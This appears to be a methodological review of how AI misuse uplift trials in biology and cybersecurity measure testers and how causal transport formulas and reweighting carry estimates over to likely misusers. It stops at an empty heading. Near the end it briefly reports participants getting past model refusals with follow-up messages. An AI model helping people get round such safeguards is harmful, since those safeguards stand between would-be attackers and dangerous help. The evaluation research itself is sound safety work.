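# Transporting AI misuse and uplift estimates from testers to likely misusers: proxies, mediators and reweighting

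## What is measured in testers, and why might it be wrong for misusers?

AI developers, governments and research institutes run studies to learn how much an AI system would help someone do harm, for instance by making it easier to prepare a biological attack or break into a computer network. The participants are students, contractors, paid online participants, laboratory staff and "red-teamers", who try to draw harmful output from a system, often before its release. They are the tester population, the people in whom researchers measured a rate or an effect. However, decisions about releasing a model, or about its safeguards, depend on the rate or effect among likely misusers, who are the target population. Transportability theory, a branch of causal inference, sets out the conditions under which researchers can calculate that quantity by combining study results with data on the target population.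 The expression they use to calculate it is called a transport formula.

Researchers cannot recruit misusers to avoid extrapolating from testers. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) gives the example of the Internet Research Agency, a Russia-backed propaganda organisation. Studying directly how it would use a new AI system would require giving it the system, which would clearly be unethical.

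### Success, uplift and misuse rate

Suppose researchers set 200 testers a difficult but harmless laboratory task, giving 100 of them an AI system and the other 100 only a search engine. Twenty people succeed in the first group and twelve in the second, so the success rate with AI is 20%. Uplift is the change in people's performance on a harmful or harm-related task caused by access to an AI system, which is 8 percentage points here. The misuse rate is the share of people, or of attempts, in which somebody uses an AI system harmfully or the system gives harmful help. The study doesn't show how many people would choose to misuse the system, because the researchers told everybody to attempt the task.

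People can easily mistake a tester's success with a chatbot for uplift. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers and the press took notice, although nobody had checked whether the students would have done as well with Google. In Goldstein and Sastry's framework, such an exercise is evidence about plausibility, meaning whether the system can do the task at all. Uplift is assessed at a second stage, performance, and misuse by real people at a third, observed use.

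*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in red-teaming, where the exercise ends once harmful content appears and published reports rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could do with ordinary tools. It recommends at least three conditions: people working with conventional tools, the AI system working alone, and people working with the system. The AI-only condition is important for transport because, if the system does as well alone as it does with a person, the person may simply be passing on its output, and who that person is should then matter less.

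Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to state uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. In the example above, the ratio is about 1.7. A rise from 2% to 10% would also add 8 percentage points, but the ratio would be 5. A rise from zero gives an infinite ratio, which they treat as a flag for a wholly new capability. Ratios make it easier to compare tasks scored on different scales. But a decision about harm usually requires the number of extra successes, which depends on the difference in percentage points and the number of people who try.

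Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND has used it for any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute has linked it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to changes between model versions. The word also suggests improvement, although AI access can have no effect or a negative one.

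### The randomised comparison and its notation

Had the researchers in the example let people choose whether to use AI, the comparison could have misled them. Keen people might have chosen it more often, and keen people might have succeeded more often anyway. The notation P(y | x) stands for the probability of outcome y among people who happen to have x. P(y | do(x)), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for the probability of y if somebody sets X to x for everyone, whatever they would have chosen. In a randomised controlled trial a coin toss, or its electronic equivalent, decides who gets what. Nothing about a person influences the coin, so the two quantities coincide within the study, apart from chance. Writing X = 1 for AI access and Y = 1 for success:

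uplift = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

An asterisk marks the target population, so P*(y | do(x)) is the same quantity among likely misusers.

A causal diagram shows the assumptions behind such a calculation. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to whatever it directly affects. Take this one:

X → M → Y ← Z → W

AI access X changes M, and M changes the outcome Y. The trait Z also affects Y. Z affects W too, but W has no outgoing arrows, so W and Y vary together even though changing W alone would not change Y. If people chose whether to use AI, the diagram might also need an arrow from Z to X, but random assignment removes it. The diagram's main assumptions are its missing arrows, each of which means that one variable has no direct effect on another. The arrow from Z to Y means Z could change the size of the uplift, but the diagram does not show whether it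 does.

Suppose a delivery firm gives some of its drivers a satnav (X) and records whether parcels arrive on time (Y). The satnav helps newcomers much more than drivers who know every street, so knowledge of the streets is an effect modifier (Z), a trait fixed before the study that the size of the effect depends on. The firm has never tested this knowledge, but it has a record of how long each driver has lived in the city. Years of residence are a proxy (W), a measured variable that correlates with the unmeasured trait but does not itself change the outcome. Wrong turns are a mediator (M), because the satnav reduces them and parcels arrive sooner as a result. If the firm had no delivery records and instead scored its drivers on planning a route at a desk, that score would be a surrogate outcome, measured in place of the outcome that matters.

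In a misuse study, the effect modifier might be persistence and its proxy a questionnaire score. The mediator might be the stage of a task that a person reaches, and the surrogate outcome might be a benchmark score used in place of actual harm. One variable can fill two roles. If the delivery firm counted wrong turns because it could not observe late parcels, wrong turns would be both a mediator and a surrogate outcome. Researchers in this field also use "proxy" differently, in the terms "proxy task" and "proxy population". A score on a proxy task is a surrogate outcome, and a proxy population is a tester population.

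### Why random assignment protects only the testers' result

The coin flip makes the two groups of testers alike, but it doesn't make them resemble anyone else. To see how much this can matter, suppose persistence is the effect modifier in the hypothetical study, and one in five testers is persistent, compared with four in five misusers. Suppose also that the populations don't differ in any other important way.

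| Hypothetical group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less persistent people | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Persistent people | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Testers (20% persistent) | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| Likely misusers (80% persistent) | 18% | 35% | 17 points |

The trial was sound, and its estimate of 8 points is correct for the testers, but the correct figure for the misusers is more than twice as large. If the proportions in the two groups were swapped, the trial would have overstated the danger by the same amount. A larger trial would only have estimated the 8 points more precisely.

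Methodologists call this a matter of external validity, which concerns whether an effect that is real among the testers holds for other people, settings and outcomes. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from internal validity and construct validity. Internal validity concerns whether AI access caused the difference between the groups. It fails if, say, members of the control group use a chatbot at home. Construct validity concerns whether the things done and measured in the study correspond to the idea they stand for. A written plan, for example, may be a poor measure of the ability to carry one out. For this reason, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested people at a laboratory bench, arguing that there is a large gap between describing a biological design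 with an AI system's help and executing it.

A study can do well on one kind of validity and badly on another, and fixing one may damage another. For example, bonuses may bring testers' motivation closer to a misuser's, which helps external validity, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat, which could damage internal validity.

### Who takes part

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran their pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with wet-laboratory experience, randomly divided into two groups of five. They write that drawing participants from a truly representative population is "probably impossible" for this kind of study, and they expect most such studies to use college students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI. Their answer is to record individual characteristics as fully as ethical review allows and to study how uplift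 comes about, without treating the result as one number for everybody. That seems right for a group of ten, but it doesn't give a regulator a rate for misusers.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Amazon, sought "non-experts" in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) subjects. For the biological part, testers needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science, and could be studying for a degree in the field but could not have finished it. The nuclear part had no minimum requirement. These criteria are more informative than the word "novice" because they show whom the results leave out. The biological results, for example, leave out both people with no scientific training and people with a good deal of it. The researchers supplied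 the malicious intent by giving each participant a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a set of motives. A persona can direct what a tester writes, but it may not make the tester work as somebody with that history would. Random assignment cannot settle whether it does, because both groups are playing a part.

### What the people who run these studies say

Much of the practical knowledge about recruitment goes unpublished for reasons of security or commercial secrecy, so Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers. A quick literature search found 106 articles, ten of which met their criteria. They contacted the researchers who wrote those ten, staff of AI developers that had reported uplift studies, and researchers known to two senior members of the team. Each interviewee then suggested further names (snowball sampling). The team approached 53 people and interviewed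 16 in July and August 2025. Fourteen worked for institutions based in the United States and only one for an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology and seven concerned in some way with worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants, and most studies recruited whoever was easy to reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

A sample of this sort shows what a small and well-connected profession worries about. It cannot show how large the resulting errors are.

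The interviewees described two obstacles to recruitment. The first is that researchers cannot reach some populations, most clearly malicious actors. They then rely on students, professionals or domain experts, whose motivations, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries. The second is expense. One interviewee, for example, had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A bigger budget would solve only the second problem. Paskov and colleagues warn of overconfident extrapolation when researchers don't state the limits of their recruitment, particularly since policy often depends on rare or adversarial behaviour and the trials report averages.

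The other recurring worry was AI literacy, meaning skill in using AI systems. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. If so, AI literacy is an effect modifier, and it is hard to handle because it changes from year to year in both testers and misusers. Another interviewee pointed out that a trial measures how well people use AI now, while a decision to release a model depends on how well they will use it over the next few years. The interviewees suggested testing for literacy at recruitment, balancing the groups on it, training everybody beforehand, or adjusting for it in the analysis. Training reduces the differences among testers, but it also makes them less like misusers who have had no training.

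Reweighting also comes up in the interviews, but in a more limited role. It means counting some testers more heavily than others so that the group as a whole matches another group on chosen variables. Paskov and colleagues list it as one remedy for imbalance between the arms of a trial and for attrition, the loss of participants during the trial. If impatient people drop out of the control group, for example, the analyst can give more weight to the impatient people who stayed. Both uses correct the comparison within the study. Reweighting testers to match misusers uses the same arithmetic, but it also requires knowing what misusers are like.

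### What a report should say about its sample

STREAM is a standard for how AI companies report their tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 scored criteria cover benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions put to a model, but not uplift studies. In an appendix to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer preliminary guidance on uplift studies that draws on interviews with practitioners. They acknowledge that uplift could depend on many characteristics of the user, and that nobody yet fully understands which. Since researchers cannot recruit terrorists, they have to assume which characteristics matter most and try to capture those in the sample.

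They advise researchers to make that assumption explicit. Researchers should say which features they were aiming for and, if they wanted "novices", how they decided who counted as one. They should describe how they recruited people and report age, education, earlier chemical or biological experience, experience with AI and any AI training they gave. Researchers who recruited whoever was convenient should explore how this may have affected the results. McCaslin and colleagues urge particular caution with employees of AI companies, who may have more technical sophistication than many threat actors, and people with security clearance, who may know far more about the subject.

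All of this describes testers. It is half of what a transport formula needs, and the cheaper half.

### How likely misusers may differ

Goldstein and Sastry write that the likelihood of malicious use depends on the model and on the actors' skills, resources and intentions, and that these last three are hard to determine. The table splits them further and adds experience with AI and fear of being caught.

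| Possible difference | Why it could change the result | What a study can record in testers |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A beginner may be unable to use a correct answer, and an expert may not need it | Education, past work, a test before the study |
| Persistence | Months of repeated attempts offer chances that a study of a few days does not | Attempts, hours worked, dropping out; little about endurance over months |
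| Money | It buys equipment, materials and paid help | The budget and equipment that the researchers provide |
| AI experience | Practised users may get more from the same system | Past use, a skills test, logs of conversations |
| Intent | It decides whether a person tries at all, and perhaps how hard | The role that the researchers assign, and little else |
| Fear of being caught | It may keep a person away from monitored services, suppliers and helpers | Almost nothing, since testers act with permission |

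These differences could bias the testers' result in either direction. Misusers' greater persistence would probably make the result too low for them, as in the hypothetical table above. Fear of being caught might make it too high if it keeps misusers off the monitored systems that the trial tested, but could also make it too low if people afraid to consult a human expert turn to AI instead. When several differences apply at once, general reasoning can't establish whether a trial's result is too high or too low for misusers.

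Researchers have proposed two ways to imitate persistence. McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying testers a suitable hourly rate, with bonuses at milestones. Romero-Severson and colleagues see the reason for this but note that pay may attract people who care mainly about the money and approach the task with that in mind. They also propose a rule of thumb for the size of the group with AI access, under which a study would recruit about 100 people if a determined actor has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. The rule treats 100 people trying once as a substitute for one person trying 100 times. That is reasonable if success is mostly luck, but not if people learn from failure or if some could never succeed however often they tried.

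The last two rows of the table raise a different problem from the first four. Testers vary in skill and AI experience, and to some extent in persistence, so a study can at least compare testers who have more of these traits with those who have less. But real intent to harm and real fear of arrest are presumably absent from nearly every sample, and reweighting cannot give more influence to a kind of person who never took part. Reweighting therefore depends on overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the target population is also present among the testers. Without overlap, the researcher has to argue that the missing trait does not change the uplift among people whose recorded traits match, and a trial made up entirely of permitted, well-meaning people cannot test that argument.

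## What have uplift trials recorded about who gains and how?

To use testers' results to estimate uplift for misusers, researchers need to know the testers' traits, whether testers with more of a trait gained more from the AI system, and how far each tester got, as well as the average difference between the two groups. Published trials record some of this, but usually for too few people to establish which traits matter.

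### Novices in a biology laboratory

The fullest record comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events, and paid them by the hour with a bonus for finishing. Participants could have at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Undergraduates made up 81% of the group, and half of the participants came from biological subjects. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, 84% scored 10 or lower.

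Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 sessions of four hours. The tasks model part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials that the researchers chose for safety. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have the internet and the latest systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked. Everybody first took a four-hour course in using AI, so the results may not hold for people without training.

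The researchers decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with AI access having cut the success rate to about a quarter or having more than doubled it.

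The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The trial would have had 90% power at the planned rates, meaning a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. The researchers estimated that, at the actual rates, it had about 36% power to detect even a doubling of the odds of success.

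Results on the separate tasks were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Using a statistical model they had not planned before the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues take the upper limit as evidence against larger effects, which seems fair for people and tasks like those in the trial. However, the limit applies to an average, and a minority could gain much more.

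### How far people got

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them, all except the final completion of molecular cloning. This is much weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. When the researchers analysed how far each person got, they put the probability that AI access helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

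The advantage also depends on which milestone is used to measure it. In virus production, the AI group was ahead at every step, but 13.0% of it reached a preregistered milestone, compared with 13.2% of the internet group. Being further along matters for misuse only if people who get further eventually finish, and few finished within eight weeks.

Records of participants' work suggest why results differed between the tasks. The AI systems gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct materials at about the same rate, so an analysis of how AI access leads to success would have to treat a first request and a correct request as separate variables.

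### Which traits predicted success?

Hong and colleagues tested whether three traits changed the size of the uplift, but only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Their tests use odds, which are successes divided by failures. AI access multiplied the odds of success in cell culture by about 1.8, a multiplier called an odds ratio. The table shows what happened with each extra standard deviation of a trait, roughly the gap between an average person and someone who outscores 84% of the group.

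| Trait | Odds of success multiplied by | AI's odds ratio multiplied by (95% interval) | Power to detect a doubling of AI's odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal reasoning | 1.91 | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 34% |
| Biology experience | 1.02 | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 50% |
| Self-reported AI experience | 1.05 | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 48% |

People with higher reasoning scores succeeded more often, to a similar degree in both groups. Biology and AI experience barely predicted success. None of the three interaction tests, which check whether AI's odds ratio changes with a trait, was significant. The estimate for AI experience suggests smaller gains among practised users, but the interval also allows slightly larger gains.

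The timing of the measurements weakens them. An effect modifier has to be fixed before the study, but participants took the reasoning test at the end, when only 127 remained. They filled in the baseline questionnaires at the fifth session, after the AI group had begun using the systems. Reasoning scores probably change little in eight weeks, but people's accounts of their earlier AI experience might be less stable after several days with a chatbot.

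Nobody measured persistence directly. The questionnaires covered self-efficacy (belief in one's ability to succeed), perfectionism and attitudes to AI, but Hong and colleagues report no test of whether these altered the uplift. They did count attempts, but AI access itself probably affects that count, so it is not a clean measure of persistence. AI users who succeeded at cell culture typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the internet group.

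Heavier use of AI did not clearly predict success either. Participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that these systems process. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants chose how much to use AI, so this comparison was not randomized. Those who were stuck may have used AI the most, which would hide a real benefit.

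### Why a non-significant test does not mean equal uplift

It's tempting to read these interaction tests as permission to apply one uplift figure to everybody. The hypothetical trial introduced earlier shows why that would be a mistake. Its uplift was 20 points for persistent people and 5 points for the rest, a true difference of 15 points. Suppose each arm of 100 contains 20 persistent people and 80 others. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimated difference, is then:

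√(0.40 × 0.60/20 + 0.20 × 0.80/20 + 0.15 × 0.85/80 + 0.10 × 0.90/80) ≈ 0.15, or 15 points

Each term is the variance of one of the four success rates. A test at the usual 5% level counts a difference as significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 30 points here. The true difference is half that, so the trial would detect it only about 17% of the time. The rest of the time, a researcher who took the nonsignificant result as evidence of equal effects would estimate misusers' uplift at about 8 points, when the correct figure is 17 points.

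With the same mix of people, the trial would need about 1,600 testers for 80% power. If half the testers were persistent, it would need about 860. Researchers who know which trait matters can therefore save a lot of money by recruiting for it.

The power figures in the table above come from the same reasoning, using standard errors implied by the published intervals. For example, if each additional standard deviation of biology experience doubled AI's odds ratio, and 55% of people succeeded without AI regardless of experience, about 69% of people with average experience would succeed with AI. So would about 82% of people one standard deviation above average and 52% of people one standard deviation below. AI access would then help experienced people a lot and slightly hinder inexperienced ones, and the trial had an even chance of missing a difference that large.

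Even with a larger sample, the tests would only show whether AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same amount, while decisions about harm usually depend on percentage points. If AI access multiplied everyone's odds by 1.8, someone with a 55% chance of success would gain about 14 points and someone with a 10% chance about 7. Reasoning scores strongly predicted success, so uplift in percentage points probably varied with them even if the odds ratio was the same for everyone.

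### Biology tasks at a computer

Researchers have found much larger gains when novices answer questions and write code than when they work at a bench. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across eight sets of tasks, a rise of about 3.4-fold. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

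The 57 participants formed two samples. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, switching between AI access and the internet alone. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 47 to one condition, and most did a single task.

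Comparing each of the ten participants with themselves removes lasting differences in ability, which makes good use of a small sample. But ten people are far too few to show how uplift varies with a trait, however many questions they answered. Some participants also had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, and the sample included expert red-teamers. Someone with no knowledge of biology and little practice with chatbots might have gained much less.

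Comparing novices using AI with AI systems working alone suggests that the user affected the results. On a molecular biology test, the best system alone scored 0.49, while novices using AI scored 0.25. The scores would have been about equal if the novices had simply passed on the best available answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the AI systems tended to do better, although nobody was assigned to defer. The researchers also collected provisional answers and confidence ratings during the tasks. On most task sets, answers improved over time in the AI condition but hardly changed in the internet condition.

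AI access made no clear difference in one virology design task, where the AI group scored 0.53 and the internet group 0.58. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They had also given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the need to search for it, which is where AI might have helped. If so, someone who already has the right documents would gain less from AI than these trials suggest, even with the same skill and persistence as the testers.

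Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that included an expert comparison. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and worked without AI, so the result doesn't measure how much experts would gain from AI, which matters for assessing the risk from skilled misusers.

This study found roughly a 3.4-fold improvement, while the laboratory trial estimated about 1.4-fold, though both used systems from 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that AI may help more with digital work than with physical work. That's plausible, but the two studies also differed in their participants, scoring and time available, and the paper warns against comparing such estimates directly.

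### Does uplift depend on skill?

The clearest attempt to compare people of different skill levels comes from computer security. RAND ran a randomised trial with 157 people for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026). Participants came from several skill tiers, and half had AI access. They attempted three end-to-end attack exercises. Almost nobody completed the harder exercises, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants.

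The researchers call this limited evidence that novices gain more, and a rough calculation supports their caution. If the participants had been split evenly between two skill tiers and two conditions, each group would have had about 39 people. For completion rates between 20% and 50%, the standard error of the 13-point gap would be about 13 to 16 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

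Novices gained most on the first questions of an exercise. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Knowing how much each contributes would help in applying the result to misusers. A misuser who lacks basic skills might gain as much as a novice in the trial, but if AI mainly kept bored or discouraged testers going, the trial would overstate its value to an attacker who is already determined.

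Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures could understate the benefit of AI because they exclude people who failed. If AI enables slower people to finish, their times lower the AI group's average speed.

OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students in a much earlier trial, in 2024. Gupta and colleagues list the treatment as GPT-4 and a research version of it, alongside the web. Chan and colleagues describe the result as at most a mild gain in accuracy, which was not significant. If OpenAI split each population evenly, each comparison involved only 25 people with AI and 25 without. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful because testing both populations in the same conditions lets researchers estimate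 how uplift differs between them instead of assuming it.

Chan and colleagues expect people with some university biology to gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They expect specialists to gain mainly speed and breadth. These expectations are reasonable, but they rest more on argument than on trials comparing these groups. They may also be compatible with the cyber results, if uplift is greatest for people who fall just short of managing a task alone. Novices would then gain most on easy tasks, and partly trained people on harder ones. To test this, a trial would need participants at several skill levels and tasks at several levels of difficulty.

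Amazon's trial could not show whether people with some training gain most, because its eligibility rules excluded experts and most untrained people. Gupta and colleagues say they left out most untrained people because they could not act on an AI system's guidance, and experts partly because existing expertise would inflate the measured effect. The worry about experts seems misplaced in a randomised trial, where expertise raises performance in both groups. Experts with little to gain would be more likely to lower the average effect. There may still be good policy reasons to concentrate on people with some training.

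### Written plans and a small pilot

The 527 participants in Amazon's trial wrote plans, which experts graded without knowing who had used AI. Gupta and colleagues compared people who planned with AI from the start with people who planned without it. They also had some people write a plan without AI and revise it with AI on another day. They counted uplift as "material" if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale in both comparisons. Uplift was material in the radiological part of the trial but not in the biological, nuclear or chemical parts. In the chemical part, only revised plans improved, in their operational aspects.

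Nobody revised a plan without AI, so the improvement on the second day mixes the effect of AI with that of extra hours and a fresh look, both of which a patient misuser would have anyway. Requiring an improvement in the other comparison as well gives some protection against a false alarm. The researchers recorded earlier AI experience and tried to balance the groups on it, but do not report uplift by experience. With about 45 people in each group in each part, such a breakdown would have been very imprecise.

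The Los Alamos pilot, at the other extreme, tested ten employees on a routine three-day laboratory exercise. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave five of them the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and gave the other five the internet alone. Three of the five with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would put the AI group at least this far ahead about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished all three days. A chemical test confirmed the product for three of the four with AI and two of the three without.

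The pilot is more useful as a record of where people failed. One of the ten people failed on the first day of the first attempt, and five of the remaining nine failed on the second day. This suggests that help matters most on the second day. However, an expert helped anyone who got stuck, so the results do not show what these people could have achieved with AI or the internet alone.

### The AI system has changed as well

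Misusers may differ from testers in the AI system they use as well as in who they are. Hong and colleagues used systems available in mid-2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived only in the last few weeks of the trial. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 became available about halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it. RAND's trial ran into January 2026, but all the systems that Aguirre and colleagues name date from 2025. Gupta and colleagues published in 2026 and identify their system only as a pre-release frontier model.

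If X = 1 is access to the system in the trial, someone using a later system receives a different treatment, X = 2. The trial has no data on P(y | do(X = 2)) for anyone, persistent or not.

The hypothetical trial shows why reweighting can't fix this. Giving its persistent testers more weight produces the correct uplift for misusers of the tested system, 17 points. A later system might raise the success rate to 60% for persistent people and 20% for the rest, while success without AI stays the same. The uplift for misusers, four in five of whom are persistent, would then be 34 points. No weighting of the old results can produce that figure, because the uplift in the trial was only 20 points even among persistent people.

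Evidence on how much the choice of system matters is limited. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 trial by Anthropic in which performance rose 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Claude Sonnet 4. Each condition had only eight to ten people, so chance could explain the difference. The laboratory trial offers no better comparison, because participants chose freely among the systems.

The treatment in an uplift trial also includes the system's safeguards. Hong and colleagues used systems without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. After its trial, Amazon added training data aimed at the problems it had found and updated its content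 filters. On retesting, the radiological result no longer met the standard for material uplift, so the original estimate describes a version that Amazon did not release.

The comparison condition also becomes outdated. Most of these trials gave the control group ordinary web search and blocked AI tools, but people who cannot get the newest system today can still use older ones. A company about to release a model therefore needs to know how much the model adds to what those older systems provide. That could be much less than its uplift over web search alone.

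The direct remedy is to randomly assign new participants to the old or new system, which would measure the change itself. But Romero-Severson and colleagues expect a laboratory study to take weeks or months, too long to repeat for every release, and they note that a new interface alone could alter uplift. They propose running a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps, then building automated tests of those points for each new system. These tests would be easy to repeat, but somebody would still have to show that a system's scores predict what people can do with it.

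## When does reweighting by measured traits give the right answer?

Suppose the AI system has not changed since a trial, and the only worry is that likely misusers differ from the testers. If the researchers recorded the traits that matter, they may be able to correct for this by reweighting the testers to resemble the misusers. The arithmetic is short, but it is justified only under certain conditions, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) set out in *External Validity*. They complain that researchers prefer to list "threats" to a result, which looks prudent, rather than invite criticism by stating the assumptions under which the result would carry over.

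In a hypothetical trial, 100 testers attempt a task that requires skill, 50 with AI access and 50 without. In each group, 20% of testers are highly skilled, compared with 60% of likely misusers.

| Hypothetical group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill people | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| High-skill people | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Testers (20% high-skill) | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
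| Likely misusers (60% high-skill) | 14% | 28% | 14 points |

The last two rows are weighted averages of the first two. For example, the success rate for misusers with AI is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28%. Nobody ran a trial on misusers, so to calculate the last row we have to assume that misusers succeed as often as testers of the same skill level.

### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim's method makes that assumption visible. A researcher starts with a causal diagram that applies to both populations, then adds a node marked S with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between them. A variable's mechanism is whatever determines its value, including background factors that the diagram leaves out. The result is a selection diagram. In the example, with Z for skill, it is:

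X → Y ← Z ← S

The arrow from S to Z means that the mix of skill may differ between testers and misusers, not that it must. An unnecessary S node can therefore only make the conclusions too cautious. Leaving out an S node that belongs in the diagram is worse, because it can make the conclusions wrong.

There is no arrow from S to Y, which means that people with the same skill and AI access succeed equally often in both populations. This is a strong claim about misusers because it rules out any difference in equipment, time or willingness to continue after failing, unless Z includes these factors or they don't affect success. A researcher who couldn't rule out any differences between the populations would have to draw an arrow from S to every variable, and the trial would then provide no information about misusers.

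The right calculation depends on where S points.

| Where S points | What may differ | What to do with the trial's uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Only at X | Who chooses to use AI | Apply it unchanged |
| Only at Z | How common each level of skill is | Recalculate it for the misusers' mix of skill |
| At Y | Something else that affects success | Find and measure it, or get evidence from misusers themselves |

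### Deriving the formula

Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect directly transportable if it is the same in both populations, so a researcher can apply it without adjustment. To check this in a selection diagram, the researcher deletes any arrows into X, because a trial assigns X at random, and then looks for an open path from S to Y. If there isn't one, the effect is directly transportable. The example has an open path, S → Z → Y, so the testers' effect of 8 points may be wrong for misusers.

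Holding skill fixed blocks that path. Among people with equal skill and equal AI access, testers and misusers would then have the same chance of success. A set of variables is S-admissible if, once it and AI access are held fixed, the outcome is independent of which population a person belongs to. Here skill alone is S-admissible.

Holding more variables fixed can make an estimate worse. When two arrows on a path meet at a variable, the path is already blocked, and holding that variable fixed opens it. This is one reason proxies need separate treatment.

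Once a researcher has an S-admissible set of traits fixed before the study, the transport formula follows in a few steps. Write s* for "in the target population" and Σz for a sum over every level of skill:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

= Σz P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σz P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first line restates what the asterisk means. The second divides the misusers by skill and averages their success rates. The third replaces the misusers' success rate at each level of skill with the testers' rate, which S-admissibility permits. The fourth holds because AI access cannot change a trait fixed beforehand. Everything in the last line can be measured without giving AI to a misuser, because the success rates come from the trial and P*(z) is the misusers' mix of skill.

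The formula gives 28% with AI and 14% without, so the uplift is 14 percentage points. In general, if a share q of misusers is highly skilled, the uplift is 5 + 15q points, so guessing q wrong by 10 percentage points changes the uplift by only 1.5 points.

With real results, the estimate can move in the other direction. In RAND's cyber trial, novices gained 18 points on the easiest exercise and technical participants gained 5. The formula gives an average gain of 7.6 points for a population that is four-fifths technical and 15.4 for one that is four-fifths novices. These figures only illustrate the method, since the trial did not establish that the two groups differ.

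Pearl (2015), in *Generalizing Experimental Findings*, traces the formula to eighteenth-century demographers, who used death rates at each age to predict the overall death rate of another population. The newer contribution is the condition for using it, which is that the two populations must share the relevant causal mechanisms. A researcher cannot establish this just by comparing the populations' statistics.

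### The potential-outcomes version

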